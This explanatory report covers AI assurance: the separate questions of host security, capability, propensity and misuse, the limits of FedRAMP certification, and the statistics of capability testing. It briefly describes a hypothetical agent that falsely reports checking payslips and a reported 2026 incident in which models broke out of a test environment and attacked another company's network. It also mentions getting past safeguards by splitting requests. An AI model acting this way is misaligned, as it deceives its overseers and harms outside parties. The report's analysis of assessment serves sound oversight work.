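# What AI certification checks, and what it leaves unchecked

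## What can someone mean by asking whether an AI system is safe?

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence in a claim about an AI system, using evidence that someone has checked. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British market for it in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The system's developer, the organisation using it, or an outside firm can do this work. The assessor is whoever examines the evidence and reaches a judgement. An assessor or a public authority may then issue a certificate, a formal statement that a named object meets a named standard. Accreditation is a check on the assessors themselves, which a national body called UKAS performs in Britain. The British plans cover the quality of assessors but not the certification of AI products, though the government expected the plans to fit alongside a product regime if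 one emerged.

Safety engineers set out this kind of confidence in an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), follows the same pattern. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the argument is the weak part for AI agents. Testers examine one version of a system on a sample of cases, in conditions they chose and with the measures they had. Their results support a claim about the system in use only as far as the version, cases, conditions and measures match that use. If nobody argues that they match, the conclusion is unsupported, even if the paperwork is complete.

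Two buyers of the same product can have different grounds for trusting it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals with an identical diagnostic model, which is 94% accurate at both. One hospital introduced the model through a randomized rollout, so it can compare results with the older standard of care, and it logs the occasions when clinicians overrule the model. The other let clinicians start using the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to rely on the model. How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes, and Srivastava and Sah want organisations to set that threshold before they look at the evidence.

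People also use "the AI" to mean several things. The model is the trained network, which consists largely of weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. The host is the computers, networks and storage the model runs on. Someone who tests one of these may learn very little about the others.

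Suppose a government agency wants an AI agent to process benefit claims. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, rather than only answering questions. This one would read application forms and payslips, look up records, write to claimants about missing documents and recommend a payment. A vendor offers such an agent, running on rented cloud servers. Before signing, an official asks the vendor whether the system is safe, and the vendor says yes. The official could have meant at least four things.

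### Four questions

To distinguish these meanings, Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, argues in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same") that when someone has to certify or regulate a system that includes AI, we should ask which claim they are making, within which system boundary, against which class of risk, and on what evidence. The table divides these four questions into five parts and applies them to the agency's four possible meanings.

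| Question | Object examined | Property claimed | Conditions | Failure feared | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the host secure? (host security) | The computers, networks, accounts and stored data through which the model runs | People without permission cannot read, change or shut down what is there | A stated boundary and a stated kind of attacker | Theft of claimants' records or of the weights; tampering; outage | Checks of settings and access rights, records of repairs, simulated attacks by authorised experts |
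| What can the model do? (capability) | The model, with whatever tools the testers give it | It can, or cannot, do a named task when it tries | Stated tools, time, number of attempts and effort to bring out its best | Botched claims; a dangerous skill that nobody noticed | Results on tasks of known difficulty, from testers who worked hard to get the best performance |
| How does it tend to behave? (propensity) | The model within the system, instructions and tools included | It does a given thing, unforced, at a stated rate | A stated range of situations that resembles real use | An able system that treats people unfairly or misreports its own work | Many observations of its choices across those situations |
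| How much could it help a wrongdoer? (misuse potential) | The system, its safeguards and the people who can reach it | It adds no more than a stated amount to the harm such people can do | A stated kind of wrongdoer, with stated access and other help to hand | Fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons | Comparisons of people working with and without it; attempts to get past the safeguards |

Of the four, host security is the most familiar to government buyers. FedRAMP authorization, the US government's reusable security approval for cloud services, falls under host security.

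Capability and propensity are easier to confuse, because testers usually learn about both by watching what a model does. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, separate them mathematically. In standard testing theory the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds turn, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance. A tendency is different, since there can be too little of it or too much. So they multiply two curves, one that rises past a lower limit l and one that falls past an upper limit u:

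σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is now the strength of the tendency. After rescaling, the curve peaks at 1 midway between l and u and falls on both sides. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for ability again.

One illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system chooses the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. An agent that assesses benefits claims has the same problem. Even if it reads payslips well, it will turn away honest people if it is too ready to suspect fraud, and pay crooks if it is too trusting. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the tendencies of six families of language models in either direction, they predicted the models' results better from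 ability and tendency together than from either alone.

A system's misuse potential depends on what other people want to do with it, and is always judged against what they could do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. An uplift study measures the added help directly by comparing how people do on a task with the AI system and how others do with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. A fraudster gains little from an agent that explains benefit rules already on the agency's website, but more from one that reveals which wording gets a claim through. Access matters as much as the model does, so the same agent would have a different misuse potential if it were available to the general public instead of ten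 trained caseworkers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently. It proposes that auditors of the leading AI companies cover four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The first three match rows of the table. Capability isn't on the paper's list, presumably because an ability does harm only through a bad tendency, a mistake or a bad actor. The table has no row for social phenomena, or for value for money, which Srivastava and Sah would certify separately so that an organisation could call a system fit to operate and still stop paying for it. The four questions are therefore a minimum for the agency, and it will have others.

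### How the answers come apart

An AI system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. Suppose a vendor's data centre passes every security check, and nobody has broken in or ever will. The model running there marks every payslip as checked against the tax records, but in a fifth of cases it never opened those records. The security checks can't detect this because no intruder is involved. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a milder real-world case, in which a medical AI system is well protected against data breaches but unsafe because of the biases built into it.

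A model may be able to forge a convincing payslip and find holes in the agency's payment software when testers push it, yet do neither in two years of handling claims. It would look dangerous to someone who saw only the capability results and harmless to someone who saw only its record, and both would be reading their evidence correctly. The agency's conclusion should depend on how closely those two years resemble the years to come. A capable system can also behave badly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe one that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias, so its assignments are unfair or inefficient even though it could have found the best ones.

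Good conduct doesn't rule out misuse either. An agent might be accurate, candid and patient with everyone who writes to it. A gang could still ask it, one reasonable question at a time, which household circumstances raise a payment and which documents the agency accepts as proof, and then use the answers to file three hundred false but internally consistent claims. Each answer would be a proper response to the question. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful output from protected systems by breaking a request into smaller steps, and the gang's method is a mild version of that.

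The last case is possibly the most common. The agency uses a small model to sort incoming letters into "housing", "disability" and "other". The model runs on a badly maintained server that also holds the bank details of everyone who wrote in, and those details could be stolen. This is a risk even though the model itself can't do anything dangerous, doesn't behave in worrying ways, and would be of no use to a criminal.

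### Three ways to run the questions together

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and Zhao thinks this causes practical problems. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer argues that it has a safeguard for every hazard the engineers identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could install a version that changes how the car detects objects. This security problem would undermine the safety argument. Zhao argues that if the review documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never request evidence about the signatures. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security.

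People disagree about how to use the words "safety" and "security". Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. Lin and colleagues use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. So if a fraudster words a request to get past the benefits agent's filters, Bengio and colleagues can count the harm as a safety problem, while Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure. The broader meaning of "safety" also combines at least two of the agency's questions, propensity and misuse potential. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Zhao takes the change as proof that the words serve different purposes.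 The Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), worried that it could mean a dangerous narrowing of focus. The agency learns little from either word until the vendor specifies what could go wrong and who or what would cause it.

Even people who use terms carefully can answer one question with evidence that belongs to another. The vendor might respond to a worry about false reports with a certificate for its data centre. Or it might show that the agent refused a tester's request to forge a payslip, and conclude that the agent can't forge one. Researchers make this mistake too. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that tests of a model's tendencies often also measure its ability or its training to refuse. When the questions vary in difficulty, a wrong answer may come from bias or may just mean the question was too hard. The researchers made their own questions easy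 so that ability would not affect the results. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for a wider class of such mistakes, in which someone examines one part in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole.

Evidence that a system is safe in one sense is sometimes good evidence that it is safe in another. For example, a model that can't write software won't write malicious software for anyone, whatever its tendencies. But somebody has to make that argument and show that the model really can't write software.

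A third way to lose the distinctions is to answer each question properly and then combine the answers into one grade. There is demand for this, since the assurance framework in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) has to let consumers, governments and businesses rank systems by trustworthiness. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a scheme for an overall grade from 1 to 4. Assessors rate each stage of a system's life, and the lowest stage sets the overall grade. This is better than an average, because excellent work at one stage cannot offset poor work at another. But a stage gets a 1 if the assessors lacked the access to rate some part of it, and a 2 if they could rate everything and gave some part the lowest mark. A buyer who ranks by overall grade would therefore put a product that nobody could fully inspect below one that assessors inspected fully and found deficient.

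That scheme does at least report the stage ratings next to the overall grade. The four questions are harder to combine because they have no common unit. The letter-sorting model on its neglected server and the deceitful model in its excellent data centre might both score 2, even though the agency can fix the server in a month and may have no idea how to fix the deceitful model.

People have to separate two things before they can study how one affects the other. This is Zhao's reply to the objection that there is little point in separating safety from security because they constantly affect each other. The four questions are separate in the same sense, though their answers can depend on each other. For example, an intruder who replaces the weights on the vendor's servers also makes every earlier test of the agent's behaviour out of date.

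## What does a FedRAMP authorization say about an AI service?

Suppose the vendor tells the benefits agency that its agent is safe because the service has FedRAMP authorization. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is a small office in the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's buying. The Obama administration set it up after telling agencies in 2011 to move to cloud services, which are software and computing power that a company runs and customers use over the internet. Each agency used to vet cloud services separately. Under FedRAMP, a company goes through one security assessment, and every agency can reuse the results.

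A FedRAMP authorization has officially been called a FedRAMP Certification since 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, FedRAMP changed the word to avoid confusion with the Authorization to Operate, the approval each agency issues itself. FedRAMP defines certification as a statement that a cloud service has completed a standard security assessment, and that the assessment is adequate for agencies to use in their own decisions. So the certificate concerns only one of the agency's four questions, host security, and covers less of it than most buyers would guess.

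### From application to use

Agency staff first have to work out whether FedRAMP applies, which depends mostly on the information the service will handle. In FedRAMP's examples, an AI coding assistant needs certification if it works on an agency's private code but not if it works on public code. Staff can use an ordinary chatbot without certification as long as they give it only public or non-sensitive information. Payslips are sensitive, so the benefits agent would need certification if the vendor sold it as a shared service to several agencies. If the vendor had written it for this agency alone, to run in the agency's own part of a commercial cloud, only the cloud would need certification.

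A FedRAMP certificate applies to a particular service and covers the specific computers, software and stored data within its boundary. In August 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud for US government customers would offer two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also offers them to agencies through its own certified product, ChatGPT Enterprise. The models have the same names in both places, but the machines, staff and access rules are different, so OpenAI's certificate provides no evidence about Amazon's hosting.

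Inside the boundary, the assessment covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of government data. For the benefits agency, confidentiality means that strangers can't read the payslips, integrity means that nobody can secretly alter them, and availability means that caseworkers can open them when they need them. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), a draft policy on AI products, states that authorization "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality". An agent could therefore protect the payslips in all three ways and still misread every one.

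FedRAMP used to sort services into three impact levels, Low, Moderate and High, according to how much harm a breach could do. The 2026 rules replace these with four classes. Class A is a new entry level for companies that plan to move to a higher class. Class B replaces Low and suits small-scale or light use. Class C replaces Moderate and suits services that a whole agency uses. Class D replaces High and is for services whose failure could severely disrupt an agency or cause deaths.

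FedRAMP's classes differ in how much information the provider must share and how much reporting it takes on. In the explanation it published with its draft rules in May 2026, FedRAMP called the classes "unrelated to the overall security" of a service. In a July blog post, FedRAMP (2026) told providers that the classes let them scale their "level of assurance". The two statements are compatible, because more evidence can justify more confidence in a service without the service being any more secure. A busy buyer will probably mistake the classes for grades of security, since even Davis Wright Tremaine, a specialist law firm, described them as "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service".

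FedRAMP has two types of certification, Rev5 and the newer 20x. Rev5 applies the security controls that the government uses for its own systems to commercial services. To meet them, companies have typically built a separate government edition of their product. 20x is for services built on infrastructure that FedRAMP has already certified. The company reports on up to 46 short statements about its security, listed in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), and uses automated checks to show that they remain true. The statements cover areas such as staff training, account management, backups and event logging. 20x isn't open to Class D services yet, although FedRAMP (2026) published requirements for a pilot in October. It will soon be the usual route for all other services, since FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

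An outside firm that FedRAMP recognises then examines the company's evidence. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, when a company applies directly to FedRAMP, this assessor must verify every rule and be ready to explain its findings, but it no longer recommends for or against certification. The assessor gives its assessment to the company, which keeps it on file, and FedRAMP decides. On the older path, a federal agency sponsors the service and approves it for its own use, then FedRAMP checks that the package is complete.

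Each agency must still give its own approval before using a certified service. FedRAMP tells agencies to authorize their own implementation of the service, rather than the service itself. For the benefits agency, that implementation would include which staff can log in, which databases the agent can search and whether it can send letters without a caseworker's approval. An agency official accepts the risk, because FedRAMP doesn't accept risk on anyone's behalf. FedRAMP's (2026) draft rules for agencies would also require officials to read the provider's regular reports and consider whether changes to the service alter the risk they accepted.

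### Data, weights and what the model can reach

Calling an AI service's host "secure" could mean that outsiders can't get at customers' data, that thieves can't copy the model's weights, or that the model can't act beyond the computers it runs on. FedRAMP's indicators cover these three kinds of security very unevenly.

Customer data gets by far the most attention. Providers must encrypt or otherwise protect information, give each user and device only the access it needs, keep central logs that resist tampering, and test whether they can recover from an incident. One indicator, optional in some cases, is that they promptly delete an agency's data on request, including from backups where appropriate.

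No indicator mentions model weights. The general protections still apply to them, since weights are files on the provider's machines, and the required integrity checks might detect an intruder replacing them. But the certificate covers only the certified service, not the copies a developer keeps where it trains and tests its models, and sometimes on another company's servers. The certification class reflects how heavily agencies rely on the service, not how well the weights are protected, so a Class B product for light use could run a model that a foreign intelligence service would try hard to steal. Some AI companies' own safety frameworks include separate commitments about protecting weights.

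Several indicators would hinder a model that acts beyond its host. Providers must limit inbound and outbound network traffic, define what each service is allowed to do, control the accounts that software uses, and lock privileged accounts when they see suspicious activity. These limits would apply to a model as they do to any other program. But no indicator requires an assessor to test the model itself by giving it a task and checking whether it looks for a way around the limits. The benefits agent could also do plenty of damage within these limits, because the agency has given it permission to search records and write to claimants.

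In July 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, breached a testing environment and then attacked the network of the AI company Hugging Face. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* quotes FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, as saying afterwards of companies that approach information security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". But OpenAI's certificate covers ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, through which customers connect their own software to the models, and presumably not the environment where OpenAI tests unreleased models. OpenAI still had its certification in November.

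### What FedRAMP has asked of AI products

FedRAMP once planned to consider how well models perform, but only to decide which applications to review first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had directed it to prioritize generative AI. The January 2024 draft of the plan listed three kinds of product: chat interfaces, tools for writing and fixing code, and image generators. Three services of each kind could move near the front of the queue.

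To qualify for priority, a company would report its score on a public benchmark, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, or HumanEval, a set of programming problems. FedRAMP intended to require a score in the top quarter of each benchmark's leaderboard. It stated that it would use the scores to decide eligibility for priority, not to judge a product's overall quality. The draft also mislabeled HumanEval as a test of "scientific reasoning", which suggests that the security office had little experience with AI benchmarks.

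GSA dropped the benchmarks after receiving more than 200 public comments. *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) announced the final version that June, which instead used model cards, documents in which developers describe what a model is for and where it falls short. The final version also barred the prioritised services from using government data for general AI training unless the agency opted in. The switch to model cards was probably an improvement, since a high exam score is little help in judging whether a product suits an agency, and a list of known limitations might be more useful. But in both versions the information about the model only affected a company's place in the queue, and the security assessment that followed was the normal one.

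By August 2025, FedRAMP had also dropped the model cards. Its new criteria (FedRAMP, 2025) were for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. A product needed the account features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on and control over who can do what. It had to keep customers' data separate, so that nothing a model learned from an agency's data would leave that agency's environment without permission. It also needed demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. Finally, it had to be listed on GSA's main purchasing schedule and be ready for 20x within two months. The criteria did not cover how a model behaves or what it can do beyond holding a conversation.

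ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the list. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had received 20x Moderate authorization, which was a pilot certification. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, was the first company to get a Class C certificate under the full 2026 rules. Nearly 100 products were then going through the 20x process, including some from Anthropic.

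### When the provider changes the model

Cloud services are updated too often for a certificate to be useful if it lapsed with every update. FedRAMP used to make providers request permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains that this had encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products, and that FedRAMP wanted agencies to get new capabilities "without undue delay". FedRAMP now lets providers notify their customers instead. The provider decides which category a change belongs to and keeps records of the decision in case FedRAMP wants to see them. The table summarises the categories in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

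| Category | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches; adding computing capacity | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, for example by bringing in a new outside company or training on the data | Give notice at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before; report within 5 business days after finishing, and within 5 after checking the result |
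| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Go through a new assessment |

Whether an AI change is adaptive or transformative depends on where the data goes. Switching to a much stronger model is adaptive if it runs on the same machines and reads the same payslips, but the change is transformative if the old model starts sending payslips to a new subcontractor. This makes sense for data protection because the stronger model creates no new place for payslips to leak from. In the notice, the provider must describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on customers, and include an analysis of the business or security impact and any new risks. The provider can add more, but doesn't have to include any test of the new model's abilities or behavior.

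A new model can reach federal customers quickly under an existing FedRAMP certification. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to the public on 9 July 2026, and its spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that federal customers had them one day later under the existing certification. When OpenAI announced that certification in April, it named GPT-5.5 as the model.

No public record shows which category OpenAI used. In April it had said it would add features through change notifications, which go to customers and other "necessary parties" but needn't be public. OpenAI may have followed an earlier version of the rules, since the new ones had been available for only six days, were voluntary, and don't bind existing certificates until January 2027.

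The dates point towards an adaptive change. If the 2026 rules for transformative changes had applied, OpenAI would have had to notify its government customers by late May, about a month before it showed the models to a select group of partners. For an adaptive change, it could have sent the notice as late as 24 July, so an agency might have used GPT-5.6 for two weeks before hearing about it officially.

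Suppose the benefits agency had tested its agent on GPT-5.5 and found that it flagged about as many honest claimants as an experienced caseworker does. The new model might flag fewer, or twice as many. The certificate would remain valid either way, but the agency's test results would describe a model it no longer used. FedRAMP's rules wouldn't give the agency time to repeat the tests before the switch, so it would have to arrange that with the vendor.

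### Who pays the assessor

The company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. FedRAMP's *Cloud Service Provider Responsibilities* requires providers to pay all the costs of certification, including the assessor's fees. In early 2026 FedRAMP proposed collecting figures on these fees, because the law requires it to review what assessments cost. It dropped the proposal after 30 commenters responded, some of whom warned that companies might falsify the figures. FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) describes the fees as part of a commercial agreement "that does not involve the government".

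In March 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published an investigation into how the arrangement worked for Microsoft's GCC High, a package of email, chat and other office software for sensitive government data. Starting in 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers pressed Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still didn't have what they needed, even for the email service. Microsoft had hired two firms to assess the product, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms privately admitted they could hardly get the information for a proper assessment. Kratos still recommended the product in its official assessment.

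Kratos says it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and denies that its talks with FedRAMP were back-channelling. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and blames the lack of any standard for the diagrams. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with a cover report warning of unknown risks. Its reviewers had concluded that refusing would disrupt the many agencies already using the product.

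GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that having providers pay their assessors "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards, and that assessors who find a problem should report it formally so that the provider can fix it. That is a reasonable account of how the process should work, but FedRAMP itself seems to have doubted that formal reports were enough. According to ProPublica, it had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in their reports.

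The case concerns office software under the older rules, and it doesn't show how often assessors hold back. The 2026 rules may help a little, since automated evidence leaves less to an assessor's discretion and the assessor no longer recommends certification when a company applies directly. But the payment arrangements haven't changed, and FedRAMP has few people to check whether the paperwork is accurate. ProPublica reported that it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws on the same reporting to warn agencies that are now adopting AI. According to FedRAMP's *Shared Responsibilities*, the most FedRAMP can do if a company refuses to correct a problem is revoke its certificate.

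### How buyers and sellers read the certificate

FedRAMP has said repeatedly that it doesn't certify functionality or decide whether a provider is "secure enough", and that it leaves the decision about use to the agency. It would be unfair to blame it for not testing what it never offered to test. There is a good case for this division of work. Two dozen people in one office can't know how an agent will be used in every benefits department, courthouse and laboratory, but the agencies know or can find out. A standard security review also saves each agency from repeating the same checks on encryption and backups.

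Some people think FedRAMP's role is too narrow even within security. White House guidance from 2024 called for an expert programme that could "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. GSA now says FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the guidance, told ProPublica that the public won't expect to hear that FedRAMP is "just a paper-pusher" after a security failure.

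Announcements about certified AI products only partly reflect the limits of certification. In April, OpenAI said that use of its products was "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions", but it also promised agencies that they would no longer have to choose between cutting-edge AI and "trusted deployment environments". That promise is defensible if "environment" means the host, but an official could easily take it to mean that the model is trusted too. Perplexity went further by calling its certification a step in its commitment to giving public servants "accurate" AI, although none of FedRAMP's indicators measures whether an answer is accurate. The government has been imprecise too. GSA introduced its 2024 policy as a framework for "safe and easy AI adoption", but the policy only decided which companies went first in the queue for security review.

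Companies must also have certification to take part in OneGov, GSA's discount programme for government technology. The Department of Health and Human Services used OneGov to make several GPT-5.6 models available to all its staff in late July. In September, OpenAI agreed with GSA to waive its licence fee for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Many more offices will now have to judge whether the product suits their work, and ProPublica found that even federal agencies often lack the people to review a security package thoroughly.

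An agency that does want to look further may be limited by FedRAMP's rule against duplicate demands. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) forbids agencies to require more information or materials from a certified service than FedRAMP does, unless the head of the agency or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The May draft forbade only extra security requirements. Read literally, the final rule also covers evidence about a model's behaviour, but FedRAMP may not have meant it to, since the rule keeps the old heading, "No Additional Security Requirements". If the benefits agency wanted to require the vendor's test results on how often the agent wrongly accuses claimants of fraud, a cautious official might first ask the agency head or a delegate to confirm the need.

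## What does a capability test show?

Suppose the agency head agrees that the need is real, and the vendor sends test results showing a 97% success rate on a set of practice claims. The vendor gave the agent three tries at each claim and counted the claim as solved if any of them succeeded. The agency head expects the agent to get 97 claims in a hundred right, but the result doesn't show that it will do so with only one try at each.

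*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) works through the same numbers for an agent that rebooks flights. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, its chance of at least one success in three independent tries (written "pass@3") is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Its chance of succeeding all three times ("pass^3") is 0.7³, or 34.3%.

A buyer wants a floor on what a model can do, such as "the agent reads at least 98% of payslips correctly", while a safety assessor wants a ceiling, such as "the model can't break into the agency's payment software". A low pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is useful evidence for a ceiling because a thief needs only one successful break-in. The agency needs every payslip read correctly, so a high pass^3, the chance that all three attempts succeed, is useful evidence for a floor. A 70% success rate supports neither claim, because the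 agent can do the task but not reliably.

The two measures also respond differently when tools fail. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made up to 60% of three agents' tool calls fail or stall at random. Pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 dropped sharply. Even for the most resilient model, Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. An agency with unreliable databases would notice this loss of consistency, but a thief who can retry until one attempt succeeds might not.

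Showing that an agent meets a minimum success rate also takes more trials than a buyer might expect. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, 20 successes in 20 independent trials give a 95% lower confidence limit of only 83.2% for the success rate. An agent that reads all 20 payslips in a test correctly might still have an error rate of one in six.

### Getting a model's best performance

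Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance from a model. To establish the minimum performance to expect, they should copy the conditions in which the agency will use the agent, but to establish the maximum, they need to try at least as hard as an attacker would.

Testers can raise a model's score in several ways. Tools let the model run code or look things up instead of working from memory. Extra attempts give it more chances to get lucky or correct itself. A larger computing budget, usually counted in tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), lets it work longer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, can teach the model the expected format or make it less likely to refuse. It can also add skills the model didn't have. In that case the testers are measuring a different model, though someone who stole the weights could fine-tune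 them the same way.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that lists fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and teams of agents, and promises to account for the resources attackers would have. The reviewers scored the policy 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources the company thought attackers would have and how much computing power it put into fine-tuning.

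McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effects of some of these choices in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Working mainly at Britain's AI Security Institute, they ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They raised the token budgets above the usual limits, let the models summarise earlier work when they ran short of context space, and accepted up to 999 submissions per run. In half of the runs, they told the models whether each submission was correct.

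Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but the test used only twelve problems and the gain varied a lot. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. With extra tokens, scores rose by only 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark for which testers already allow millions of tokens, and HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which they allow very few.

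Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6.4 to 17.3 points. Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points if the models learned whether they were right and 9.3 if they didn't.

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed runs of ten models on 71 hacking exercises. All ten were still improving near the limit of 50 million tokens, so failure at that limit is weak evidence that a model can't solve an exercise. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new generation by more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), however, a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's success on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Testers can't tell whether a larger budget will help until they do the longer runs.

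These scores are too high to serve as a floor, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best submission. When they counted only the first or last submission, which is closer to how people use a model, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

### The arithmetic of "it can't"

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a copy of the agency's payment software 60 times, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The testers can find the value of p that makes this 5%:

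p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 5%. If the true rate were above that limit, 60 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the limit.

An attacker can keep trying, so the overall risk can be high even when the limit per attempt is 5%. At 4.9% per attempt, someone who tries 50 times has about a nine-in-ten chance of succeeding at least once. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success in k further tries is 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

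| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

The model's true chance of breaking in could be zero, but the testers haven't collected enough evidence to rule out a chance as high as 92%.

It is a strong assumption that the attempts are independent. Sixty attempts with the same instructions may all fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool, and an attacker who supplies the tool might succeed nearly every time. In that case, the 60 failures provide little more evidence than one failure would.

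Dangerous tasks often have several stages, so to estimate the risk, an assessor has to know whether an agent that fails at one stage must go back to the start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a four-stage task. The original testers had started each model at the beginning of each stage ten times, and it had failed every time. The paper calculates how many attempts at individual stages an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress, because it then no longer needs four successes in a row.

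Developers also report their failures in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results of zero or nearly zero. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's from a set of tasks with 30 tries at each, and Google's from tasks with 5 to 30 tries each, depending on difficulty. These numbers can't all go into the formula as if they were independent attempts. If a developer reports "0%" without giving the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a limit.

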